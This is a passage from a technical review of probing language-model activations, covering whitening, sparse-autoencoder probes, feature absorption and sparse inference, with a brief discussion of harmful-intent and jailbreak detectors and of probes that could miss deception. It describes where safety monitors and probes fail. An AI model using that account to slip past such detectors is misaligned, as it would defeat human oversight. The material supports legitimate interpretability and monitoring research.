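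The simulation by Holstege and colleagues also confirmed that shrinkage is needed. Whitening with the raw covariance gave poor accuracy when there were about as many noise coordinates as examples.

They then trained probes on the final-layer representations of networks fine-tuned for three benchmarks. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a person is blond, which is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether one sentence follows from another, and negation words are correlated with contradiction. They mainly measured worst-group accuracy, which is the probe's accuracy on the combination of label and spurious property where it did worst.

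Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 percentage points compared with raw activations and by 23.6 points compared with standardised ones. It also led to a statistically significant improvement on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature in MultiNLI, or that the task may require them. Whitening also improved two existing methods for handling spurious correlations on Waterbirds. Combining it with a third, NeuronTune, lowered worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI by 0.8 points.

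To find out why whitening helped, the researchers measured the variance along each probe's direction. Probes trained on raw activations pointed towards the directions with the most variance, while probes trained on whitened activations pointed towards directions with much less. This matches the explanation based on the penalty.

None of these experiments tested whether a probe could find a weak, sparse feature. A spurious property is correlated with the label, whereas the dominant direction in the running example is unrelated to the label and only adds noise. In both cases the penalty makes the probe rely too little on low-variance directions, so whitening should help with missed features too, but this is an inference. The covariance in the benchmarks also came from the training examples, unlike in the procedure above, and two of the three benchmarks use images.

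### When whitening makes a probe worse

Forooghi and colleagues got the opposite result on text. They trained linear classifiers on sentence representations from eight models, for seven tasks such as judging the sentiment of a film review. Whitening lowered the average accuracy for every model, from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA. Accuracy rose in only one of the 56 combinations of model and task, by 0.14 points.

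Part of the loss probably comes from inverting a poorly estimated covariance. Forooghi and colleagues whitened without shrinkage, and LLaMA's representations have 4,096 dimensions. LLaMA's accuracy fell from 90% to 61% on a dataset of 3,777 sentences, but it fell only about 10 or 11 points on three datasets with 10,000 or more sentences. Noise in the covariance is unlikely to explain the whole loss, because BERT, with only 768 dimensions, also lost about two points on each of those larger datasets, where the estimate should have been fairly accurate.

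Wadia and colleagues describe a more general problem with whitening. A network with a fully connected first layer, trained by gradient descent from random weights, can learn from its inputs only through the inner products between examples. If there are no more examples than dimensions and a researcher whitens training and test data together, all examples become perpendicular to one another. Each test example is then equally similar to every training example, so the network's predictions are useless. Wadia and colleagues expect the harm to be minimal when examples far outnumber dimensions. The procedure above avoids the extreme case because it estimates the covariance from a large separate dataset, but whitening with a few dozen labelled examples would come close to it.

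Even with the true covariance, whitening can hurt if the concept lies in a high-variance direction. Suppose a second concept in the running example has a strength of 20 and lies exactly along *u*. The table gives the average AUC of a probe trained on 100 positives and many negatives, using the true covariance with different amounts of shrinkage.

| Shrinkage *γ* | Weak target, strength 0.3 | Strong concept along *u* |
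|---|---|---|
| 0 (full whitening) | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 1 (no whitening) | 0.51 | 0.92 |

The strong concept dominates the activations, so the difference of means finds it easily. Full whitening scales that concept down and amplifies the estimation error in the 999 other directions. Amari and colleagues found a similar trade-off in regression. Ordinary gradient descent did better when the signal was spread evenly over all directions or followed those with large variance. The covariance correction did better when the signal was concentrated in directions with little variance, and an intermediate correction was sometimes better than either.

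The best amount of shrinkage depends on where the concept lies, which the researcher doesn't know in advance. She can use held-out labels to choose the amount, but with only a handful of positives she can barely tell an AUC of 0.54 from one of 0.58. Trying both a whitened and an unwhitened probe takes little effort, and a clear gain from whitening suggests that dominant directions were hiding the concept.

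### Where concepts lie in the spectrum

How likely whitening is to help depends on whether the concepts auditors look for tend to lie in low-variance directions. In *Concepts Whisper*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) examined 17 open language models with about 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as verb forms, grammatical contrasts and translations. For each concept, they averaged the differences between paired words' final-layer activations.

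They then compared these directions with the spectrum of each model's unembedding matrix, the final matrix, which has one direction per token. They ranked the matrix's principal directions from most to least variance and measured how much of each concept's squared length lay along each one. Their summary score is negative if a concept lies further towards the low-variance end than a uniform baseline. The average score was negative in all 17 models, with a mean of −0.28. Adding 15 more categories of meaning, such as animals and their young, barely changed the result.

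The uniform baseline makes this look stronger than it is. A random direction spreads its squared length equally over all dimensions, but the leading tenth of the dimensions can hold between a quarter and half of the variance. Random directions therefore also get negative scores, from −0.16 to −0.28 depending on the model. Acharya and colleagues compared concept directions with matched random directions and found that the concept directions lay further towards the low-variance end in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were two Llama 3.2 models, Mistral-7B and OLMoE.

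Taking the difference between paired words can also favour low-variance directions automatically, because it cancels whatever the words have in common. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the analysis with directions from trained probes and from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a large learned list of directions. These scores were also negative. However, the evidence from the probes is weak, because the probe directions in Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random directions in the same model.

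In the same study, probes on Llama-3.2-3B were more than 99% accurate on average, but on Gemma-2-9B, 21 of 26 probes had exactly chance accuracy and the rest were below 53%. Acharya and colleagues suspect that the model's normalisation caused problems because they hadn't subtracted the mean from the activations. If so, the failure came from how they prepared the data and doesn't suggest that Gemma lacks the concepts. The second step of the procedure above removes the mean.

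It is unclear what these findings imply for whitening a probe, because they concern the unembedding matrix, while interference in a probe's reading depends on the covariance of the activations. Activations could vary a lot across inputs along a direction in which the token vectors vary little. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that activation covariances may reveal additional structure. The concepts they studied are also properties of single words, and they leave open whether abstract concepts such as honesty or planning follow the same pattern.

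## Probing in a basis learned by a sparse autoencoder

Whitening can make a weak direction easier to find, but the probe still has to estimate that direction from labelled positives. A researcher who already had a list of the network's feature directions would need far fewer positives, just enough to pick the right direction from the list. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to learn such a list from unlabelled text. But in the broadest comparison so far, probes built on SAEs did slightly worse on average than ordinary linear probes.

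### Training an SAE

An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of one layer of a larger network. Its encoder converts an activation *h* into a long list of entries *z*, most of them zero, and its decoder converts the list back into an estimate *ĥ* of the activation:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

Each column of *W*_d is a direction, and together the columns form the SAE's dictionary. It usually has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Training reduces the loss

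|*h* − *ĥ*|² + *λ* Σ *z*ᵢ

averaged over a large amount of text. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that favours using few entries for each activation. If activations really are sums of a few feature directions, the cheapest way to rebuild them should be to learn those directions. Some newer SAEs penalise the number of active entries instead of their total value. Researchers call the average number of active entries L0.

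Each row of *W*ₑ, with its constant, is a linear probe followed by a ReLU. An SAE with 131,000 entries therefore contains 131,000 linear probes trained without labels, and interference affects their readings as it does any other probe's.

To detect a named concept, a researcher runs labelled inputs through the network and the encoder. She then picks the entries in the encoder's output, perhaps 16 of them, whose averages differ most between positive and negative inputs, and fits a logistic regression to those alone. She needs the labels only to choose the entries and set their weights.

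### What a perfect dictionary would save

Suppose a dictionary of *N* = 131,000 directions contains the target's exact direction in the running example. For each direction, the researcher subtracts the average reading on negatives from the average on positives. The expected difference is 0.3 for the target and about zero for the rest. With *n*₊ positives and many negatives, interference gives every difference a standard error of √(*k*/(*dn*₊)).

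Some of the wrong directions will show a difference by chance. The largest of *N* such chance differences is typically a little below √(2 ln *N*) standard errors, or 4.9 for this dictionary. The target's difference reaches that level when

*n*₊ ≈ 2 ln(*N*) × *k*/(*a*²*d*)

This gives 26 positives, compared with about 1,100 to learn the direction from scratch to a cosine of 0.7. The requirement falls by a factor of *d*/(2 ln *N*), or about 42, regardless of the target's strength. A dictionary of a million directions would raise the requirement only to 31 positives.

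| Positives | AUC of a difference-of-means probe | Chance of picking the right direction from the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 7% |
| 26 | 0.54 | about 60% |
| 45 | 0.55 | about 95% |
| 100 | 0.58 | over 99% |
| 1,100 | 0.68 | over 99% |

A researcher who picks the right direction and uses it as a linear probe gets an AUC of 0.75, the limit for a known direction.

The calculation assumes that she uses the raw reading along each direction. An SAE's encoder sets low readings to zero, which can remove most of the advantage. If about 100 of 131,000 entries are active on each input, the average entry is active on less than 0.1% of inputs. An entry along the target's direction would need a threshold of 0.98 to be active on only 0.1% of negatives. Only 1.6% of positives exceed this threshold, so the entry would be zero on all 26 positives about two times in three. The SAE probe would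 then miss the right direction even though the dictionary contains it. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) proposes replacing the encoder with sparse coding, which finds the active features by running an optimisation for each input.

### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the most thorough test of SAE probes. They used 113 datasets, each built around a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one statement follows from another. The texts ranged from 5 to 1,024 tokens. They probed the activation at the last token, where the network has processed the whole text. Their main results are for Gemma-2-9B, and they reproduced the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B, using existing public SAEs for both models.

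They compared SAE probes with five methods applied to the activations themselves:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on the leading principal components
- nearest neighbours, which classifies an input by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 entries with the largest difference in means. They used an L1 penalty, which tends to set unhelpful coefficients to zero. For Gemma, the SAEs had about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million entries. For each size, the researchers used the SAE with the highest L0, because the highest-L0 SAEs had given the best probes in a preliminary comparison.

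Kantamneni and colleagues mainly asked whether a practitioner would benefit from having SAE probes available. For each dataset, they chose the best of the five ordinary methods by its AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the options. The change in test AUC measures what the SAE probes add. This design prevents SAE probes from appearing to win by luck, as some would if researchers tried many and reported the one with the highest test score.

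With up to 1,024 training examples and no added difficulties, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, because ordinary probes do well with plenty of data. They expected SAEs to help under harder conditions, so they tested four:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
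| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples, in 20 steps | No average gain at any size |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positives, in 19 steps | No average gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped, in 11 steps | No meaningful improvement over logistic regression |
| Shifted inputs | 8 test sets that differed from the training data | Often worse than logistic regression |

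For the first two conditions, they used the same selection procedure as before. That procedure needs reliable validation data, which was not available for the other two conditions, so for those they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

SAE probes performed best on some individual datasets, and the selection procedure chose them for up to 40 datasets under some conditions. But these choices did not improve average performance. The procedure could put SAE probes at a disadvantage, because adding several of them creates more chances to choose one that did well on the validation data by luck. However, logistic regression also performed better under every condition in a direct comparison without this procedure.

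Some early results had looked better. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes initial excitement about SAE wins on some very noisy datasets. These wins disappeared when the method was chosen by validation AUC instead of by the highest test AUC.

The scarce-data result is hard to reconcile with a near-perfect dictionary. For a target of strength 1 in the running example, a difference-of-means probe trained on 10 positives and many negatives has an AUC of 0.75, while a perfect dictionary would give 0.99. A gap this large should be visible even if most of the 113 concepts are strong. Either the SAEs lacked directions for many of these concepts, their encoders discarded the relevant readings, or the concepts were not single directions.

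Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight kinds of SAE published between October 2023 and December 2024, using Gemma-2-2B. Probes performed slightly better with newer SAEs, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Inputs that differ from the training data

Researchers hoped SAE probes would do especially well on unfamiliar inputs, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful entries should have less chance to rely on accidental patterns in its training data. Kantamneni and colleagues created such inputs by translating prompts into other languages, altering the syntax of names, or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

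An SAE probe can fail on such inputs when its entries represent something narrower than the intended concept. In one task, a single SAE entry detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 on English text, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French. The entry was active on the English phrase but not on the French one. The researchers also asked a language model to rank each probe's entries by relevance and removed the least relevant ones. This raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, much less than the drop caused by the shift.

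In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results for a safety task. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get around a model's refusal to help. The 3,850 out-of-distribution test examples came from other datasets and included jailbreaks absent from training. Some of these examples looked harmful but were innocuous, such as a request to repeat a harmful sentence in capital letters.

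An ordinary linear probe reached an AUC above 0.999 even on these unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE entry could not fit the training data. Probes using about 20 entries could, and they worked well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The SAEs had been trained without conversations written by the chat model, so the researchers trained them further on such data, which closed only about half the gap. Partly because of these results, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

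Another comparison, by Wu and colleagues, covered 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. According to Shi and colleagues, linear probes and difference-of-means directions fitted on small synthetic datasets detected these concepts better than SAE entries did. The SAE for the smaller model came from a different version of that model, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

### Why training may not learn a weak, rare feature

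The training loss offers one explanation for these failures. Suppose the target in the running example occurs once in 10,000 inputs. An SAE that lacks the target's direction leaves an error of at most 0.3² = 0.09 on those inputs, which adds

0.0001 × 0.09 = 0.000009

to the average loss. The average squared length of an activation is about 100, so learning the target removes less than one ten-millionth of the initial error. If 131,000 features share the layer and 100 are active at a time, a typical feature of strength 1 occurs on 0.076% of inputs and contributes 0.00076, about 85 times as much. When entries are limited, training gains more from using them for such features, or for finer distinctions among common ones.

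Shi and colleagues describe training procedures that use 500 million tokens for a single SAE. At one in 10,000 tokens, the target would occur 50,000 times in that much text, so the problem isn't a shortage of examples.

The penalty creates a separate obstacle. Suppose an entry with the correct direction has the value *z* when the target is present at strength *a*. Ignoring interference, these inputs have the loss

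(*a* − *z*)² + *λz*

which is lowest at *z* = *a* − *λ*/2, or at zero if *a* is below *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.6, a feature of strength 1 gets an entry with a value of 0.7, but a target of strength 0.3 gets no active entry at all. A penalty on the number of active entries has a similar cutoff, because activating an entry is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than the penalty.

Training on text in which the target is 100 times more common raises its contribution to 0.0009, slightly more than that of a typical feature. But more examples do not help if the target is too weak to pass the penalty's cutoff, because passing depends only on its strength.

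Tests with known features are consistent with this account, although they don't prove that it explains the results on language models. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs trained on synthetic data recovered rare features less well than common ones. Bal ran another synthetic experiment in which 22 features had closely matching directions in a well-trained dictionary, but for two of them the corresponding entry stayed at zero whenever the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded dictionary, this happened for up to 17 features. Bal also compared probe directions for 83 concepts with the dictionary of a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found that only seven had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.5.

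A good probing score also does not show that an SAE has learned the network's feature directions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with the dictionary directions fixed at random values. Shi and colleagues report that these SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on one standard test that uses only the single best entry.

### Absorption and hedging

An SAE entry that seems to match a concept may stay at zero on some inputs that contain the concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) identified one cause. If a specific feature occurs only with a more general one, the SAE can merge the general direction into the specific feature's entry and leave the general entry inactive on inputs where the specific feature occurs.

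They demonstrated this with four features whose directions were perpendicular. When the features occurred independently, a four-entry SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then changed the data so that a "child" feature, present on 5% of inputs, occurred only when its "parent" was present, which was on 25% of inputs. The SAE learned these entries for the pair:

| Features present | Share of inputs | Parent's entry | Child's entry |
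|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| Parent only | 20% | Active | 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 0 | Active, with a direction that combines both |

Absorption lowers the penalty without worsening the reconstruction. With one entry for each feature, the average total value of the entries is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, it is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, or 0.27 if the SAE must keep every direction at length 1. The parent's entry gives no false positives, but it misses the 20% of positives that also contain the child. A linear probe along the parent's direction would detect all of them.

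In Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found an SAE entry that was active on most tokens beginning with "S" but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. Another entry, specific to "short", was active instead. Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first entry's cosine. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

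To check that the model used this contribution, the researchers set the "short" entry to zero. The model's preference for "S" over other letters fell far more than when they zeroed any other entry. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the "short" entry along the probe's direction before zeroing the entry.

They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested. None of Google's SAEs for Gemma-2-2B matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. Entries in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have few false alarms and many misses, while those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have many false alarms and few misses. According to Shi and colleagues, average absorption rates reached about 35%. These rates depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand, and they cover only the first-letter task.

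An SAE probe can compensate by including the specific entries as well as the general one, but only if the labelled positives contain enough of the specific cases to show which entries matter. A set of ten positives is unlikely to contain enough. Suppose an SAE has a general entry for deception and a separate entry for invented test results. If the second absorbs part of the first and the probe's training set has no invented test results, the probe may miss those cases.

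Absorption occurred in the toy model even though the directions were perpendicular, so it does not require superposition. When an SAE entry misses a concept, the miss is therefore not evidence that interference prevents a linear probe from detecting that concept.

SAEs with too few entries have a different problem, called hedging. Shi and colleagues describe a later paper in which Chanin and colleagues found that such SAEs merge correlated features into a single entry because this lowers the reconstruction error. If the toy model's parent and child had to share one entry, the best direction for it, ignoring constants, would be tilted about 13° from the parent's direction towards the child's. A weak feature that often accompanies a strong one could be merged with it and have no entry of its own. The shared entry would then be active whenever the strong feature is present, whether or not the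 weak one is.

Adding entries reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption, so no single size avoids both. Matryoshka SAEs are meant to reduce absorption by training small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. They were among the eight designs that showed no significant improvement in probing.

### What SAEs leave unexplained

A probe on SAE entries can't use anything that the entries omit. For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the layer used in the tests on 113 datasets, Shi and colleagues report a fitted formula for the share of variance that SAEs fail to explain:

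unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of entries)^(−0.317)

The formula gives 31% for 16,000 entries, 25% for 131,000 and 22% for a million. If it holds beyond the sizes the researchers measured, no number of entries would bring the share below 18.6%. In the running example, an unexplained quarter of the activation's variance would have a squared length of about 25, and the target adds 0.09 when present. An SAE could therefore omit the target with almost no change in its overall accuracy.

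The SAE's reconstruction error is partly systematic. Its squared length is largely predictable from the activation, and larger SAEs tend to have high error on the same inputs as smaller ones. Part of the error may come from features that the SAE hasn't learned, and part from dense structure, which varies on most inputs and so is hard to represent under a penalty that favours few active entries.

In the harmful-intent study, Smith and colleagues measured how this loss affects a probe by training one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. On new prompts of a familiar kind, the second probe's AUC was only about 0.002 lower. On unfamiliar prompts, it was 0.048 lower with the original SAEs and 0.039 lower with those trained further on chats. The lost information mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts, so a test on familiar ones would barely have revealed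 the loss.

A researcher can avoid this loss by also giving the probe the reconstruction error *h* − *ĥ*. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained a classifier on the error alone and gave its prediction to the SAE probe as an extra input. This closed the gap where the SAE probe had done worse than a probe on the activations. The error classifier by itself did about as well as the other two. The researchers suggest that the penalty makes entries too small, as in the calculation above, so part of every feature remains in the error.

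### Where SAE probes have done better

The same Anthropic study contains one of the most favourable results for SAE probes. Bricken and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons. They used an 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, and included extra biology text when training the SAEs. The probe received each SAE entry's highest value in the prompt instead of its value at the last token.

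On synthetic prompts, the SAE probes did as well as or slightly better than probes on the activations. The difference was largest on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, where the SAE probe reached an AUC of 0.96 and the activation probe 0.90. On prompts written by people, however, the activation probe was slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

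The extra biology text improved performance on every dataset except the human-written prompts. This fits the loss calculation, since a concept that is rare in general text contributes more to the loss when more of the training text is about its subject. A researcher looking for a particular concept could therefore train an SAE on unlabelled text where it is likely to occur. The DeepMind team's further training on chats helped for the same reason, though not enough to match a linear probe.

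Some of the SAE probes' advantage in the Anthropic study may have come from a weak baseline. For the activation probes, the Anthropic researchers took the highest value of each coordinate across the prompt. This makes less sense for raw coordinates than for SAE entries, because raw coordinates usually have no individual meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used the highest value of each entry beat last-token probes on 19.6% of them. When the team added an ordinary probe that learns how much weight to give each token, and allowed either last-token or whole-text versions of both kinds of probe, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. It was 2.2% when both kinds used only the last token.

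They also discuss a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues, in which SAE probes did better than activation probes on safety-related datasets. The SAE probes combined entries from many tokens while the activation probes read a single token, so the comparison has a similar weakness. The SAE probes also used the whole dictionary and recorded only whether each entry was active. Recording only whether entries were active did not significantly help on the 113 datasets.

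SAEs had a clearer advantage on data with wrong labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE entry that seemed to detect ungrammatical text. It often disagreed with the labels on sentences that did look ungrammatical. Three language models judged, by majority vote, that 25% of the sentences were mislabeled. On those sentences, the single entry was more accurate than a probe with 128 entries, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. All three were about equally accurate on the whole dataset. Since an SAE learns its entries without labels, wrong labels can affect which entry a researcher picks but not what the entry detects.

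SAE entries also help researchers find problems in the training data, because they can inspect the texts on which each entry is active. Bricken and colleagues noticed an entry for academic formatting instructions, which their classifiers treated as a sign of harmlessness. When they added such instructions to 300 harmful prompts, both the SAE probe and the activation probe classified nearly all of them as harmless. Smith and colleagues used their SAE to discover that only the harmless prompts in an early version of their dataset contained questions. They corrected this before training, so the SAE contributed to their linear probe's near-perfect score. Researchers can also find such problems by looking at the tokens on which an ordinary probe scores highest, but the 113-dataset study found this considerably easier with the existing tools for SAEs.

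### What the negative results say about SAEs

Critics argue that even an ideal SAE could do worse than an ordinary probe on these tests. A reader of the post about the 113-dataset study pointed out that a concept may be a combination of many basic features. An ordinary probe can combine as many as it needs, but an SAE probe is limited to the entries that the researcher keeps. If a concept were spread equally over 200 perpendicular features, the best 16 entries would capture 8% of its squared length and the best 128 would capture 64%. The reader also objected to using one layer for all tasks, since some concepts may be represented more simply in other layers. Someone who replied agreed that using one layer slightly favours ordinary probes but expected it to make little difference.

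In an exchange about the DeepMind results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the tests examine whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on only a few understandable concepts. This could be false even if SAEs decomposed activations perfectly. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that detecting harmful intent matters, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes succeed at it where SAE probes fail. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had performed only slightly worse, but he thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. He also said that the team changed direction because of several failed applications and known defects such as absorption, not this test alone.

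A failed SAE probe is weaker evidence that a concept is absent than a failed linear probe with the same labels. If the concept is a mixture of many features, the SAE probe can fail even when the dictionary is good and the network represents the concept well. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that harmful intent may be such a mixture, and that they can't distinguish this from a defect in their SAEs.

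Marks considers SAEs more promising when people use their understanding of individual entries to decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his colleagues tried this with a classifier that identified people's professions from short biographies. In its training data, gender predicted profession perfectly. Shi and colleagues report that a person read descriptions of the entries that influenced the classifier and removed the entries unrelated to profession. Worst-group accuracy rose from 24% to 76% in one small model, Pythia-70M, and from 18% to 50% in Gemma-2-2B. Then retraining the classifier raised these figures to 89% and 93%, close to those of a classifier trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of random entries made almost no difference. Unlike an ordinary probe, the method needed no examples that separated gender from profession. But Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered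 words from the text also works well on this task.

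## Solving for the active features one input at a time

An SAE's encoder usually measures each feature by projecting the activation onto that feature's own vector, regardless of which other features are active. If a strong feature lowers the target's reading, the encoder doesn't correct for it. Sparse inference corrects for this by finding the few features in a given dictionary that together best reconstruct the activation, so each feature accounts only for what the others leave unexplained. It runs separately on each input and needs no labels.

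### The objective and the algorithm

Let *W* be a dictionary whose columns are feature directions, and let *z* be the unknown list of feature values. Sparse inference chooses the *z* that minimises

½|*h* − *Wz*|² + *λ* Σ |*z*ᵢ|

Sparse inference minimises the reconstruction error and L1 penalty from an SAE's training loss for each activation separately, instead of fitting one encoder to all activations. The penalty is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same activation in infinitely many ways.

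The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) starts with every value at zero and repeats four operations:

1. Subtract the current reconstruction from the activation to get the residual, *r* = *h* − *Wz*.
2. Read the residual along every direction in the dictionary, which gives *W*ᵀ*r*.
3. Multiply these readings by a step size *η* and add them to *z*.
4. Move every value towards zero by *ηλ*, stopping at zero. If features can't be negative, set negative values to zero too.

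In the first round, the residual is the whole activation, so the method takes ordinary linear readings and applies a threshold. Later rounds take the same readings from the part of the activation that the features found so far don't explain.

FISTA is a faster version of ISTA that starts each step further along the direction of the previous change. Its gap from the minimum objective shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is the number of steps, compared with 1/*t* for ISTA. Both reach the same minimum from any starting point because the objective is convex.

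### A miss that no linear probe can avoid

Suppose three features share a plane, with the target along (1, 0), a second feature along (−0.5, 0.87) and a third along (−0.5, −0.87). At most two are active at once. The target has strength 0.3 and the others have strength 1.

When the target and the second feature are both active, the activation is (−0.2, 0.87). Its reading along the target's direction is −0.2, which is lower than the reading of 0 for an empty input. Changing the probe vector or threshold doesn't solve this, because the empty activation is exactly a weighted average of three positives, with 40% of the weight on the target alone and 30% on each of its combinations with another feature. A linear probe that scores all three positives above its threshold must therefore score the empty input above it too.

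ISTA finds the target. The table shows its estimates with a step size of 0.5 and *λ* = 0.02.

| | Target | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readings | −0.20 | 0.85 | −0.65 |
| After 1 step | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| After 2 steps | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| After 3 steps | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0 |
| After 5 steps | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0 |
| After 20 steps | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0 |
| True values | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first step finds only the second feature. As the algorithm subtracts more of that feature from the activation, it also removes the negative interference, so the residual's reading along the target's direction becomes positive. The penalty makes the final values slightly low. Raising it to *λ* = 0.15 would reduce the weak target's estimate to zero, and the algorithm would miss the target again.

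Sparse inference finds the right features only if they have the smallest total coefficient of any combination that rebuilds the activation. In the plane from the start of this report, the directions were (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.8), and a probe missed the first feature, its target, when the second was also active. Sparse inference misses the target too, because it can rebuild that activation from 0.17 of the second feature and 0.83 of the third, for a total of 1, while the true combination has a total of 2.

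Recovery is more reliable with more dimensions and fewer active features. Vitória Barin-Pacela, Shruti Joshi and colleagues simulated this with random directions in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. With the true dictionary, recovery became nearly perfect once the number of dimensions exceeded about 2*k* ln(*n*/*k*), for *k* active features out of *n*. If the running example has 10,000 features, with 100 active, the threshold is about 920 dimensions, so its 1,000 dimensions are just enough. The simulations had at most 10 active features, so applying the rule to 100 is an extrapolation.

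If the rule holds, sparse inference could recover the target's value of 0.3 almost exactly, while a linear probe along the target's direction has an AUC of only 0.75. But such accurate recovery requires an exact dictionary and no noise. If noise contributes as much to the activation as the features do, even removing the interference perfectly raises the AUC only from 0.68 to 0.75.

### New combinations of familiar features

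A linear probe can work perfectly on the combinations of features in its training data and fail on others. Barin-Pacela and colleagues derive a case in which all the resulting errors are missed detections. Three features, each between 0 and 1, share a plane, and the probe must detect whether one of them, the target, is above 0.5. The target occurs only with the second feature in the training data and only with the third in the test data.

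To ignore the second feature, the probe vector must be perpendicular to that feature's direction. If the directions are 120° apart and the target's is twice as long as the others, the resulting probe flags the target only when

target's value > 0.5 + 0.5 × (third feature's value)

The third feature is zero whenever the target appears in training, so the probe makes no training errors. On the new combination, it misses half the positives and raises no false alarms. Half of the test inputs are positive, so its accuracy is 75%.

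The researchers then tested several methods on larger synthetic datasets, with 50 to 10,000 features and 10 active at a time. The task was again to tell whether the target's value exceeded 0.5. In training, the target's companions always came from one half of the features, and in the test they came from the other half. The methods were:

- a linear probe, which the researchers trained on the true feature values
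- several kinds of SAE
- FISTA with a learned dictionary, which training improves by alternately solving for the feature values and adjusting the directions
- FISTA with the true dictionary, as an upper limit

The same kind of logistic classifier was trained on each method's estimated feature values. With the true dictionary, accuracy on new combinations stayed near 0.97 at every size, so these combinations are solvable in principle even though all the features overlap.

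With 500 features, the learned dictionary had an accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe. With many more features, the learned dictionary was less accurate than the probe. SAEs offered no consistent advantage over the activations themselves at any size.

The paper reports some of these results inconsistently. Its recovery score is the average correlation between true and estimated feature values, after matching each estimate to a feature. The results section gives a score of 0.95 or higher for the true dictionary, but the conclusion gives 0.83 or higher. The learned dictionary beats linear probes up to 500 features according to one passage and up to 1,000 according to the other.

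Learned dictionaries may fail at larger sizes partly because they have too little data. The number of training examples stayed at 5,000 as the number of features grew, so each feature was active in about 100 examples when there were 500 features but only about five when there were 10,000. In a separate test with 100 features, increasing the examples from 100 to 1,000 raised the learned dictionary's recovery score from about 0.5 to 0.98. The SAEs did not benefit in the same way, and most levelled off at about 0.35 to 0.45.

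The linear probe also looks better when measured by AUC, which stayed at about 0.93 on new combinations even when its recovery score had fallen to 0.07. With 1,000 features, its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.88 as more features became active at once, while the AUCs of the SAEs and the learned dictionary fell towards 0.5. The linear probe misclassified many individual inputs on new combinations, but its AUC stayed well above the 0.5 expected by chance. The target feature was active in every test input on new combinations, so the test measured recovery of the feature's value, not detection of its presence.

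### Whether the encoder or the dictionary is at fault

An SAE could fail on these data because its encoder finds the wrong features or because its dictionary contains the wrong directions. To separate these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. In another version, they started FISTA from the encoder's output instead of from zero.

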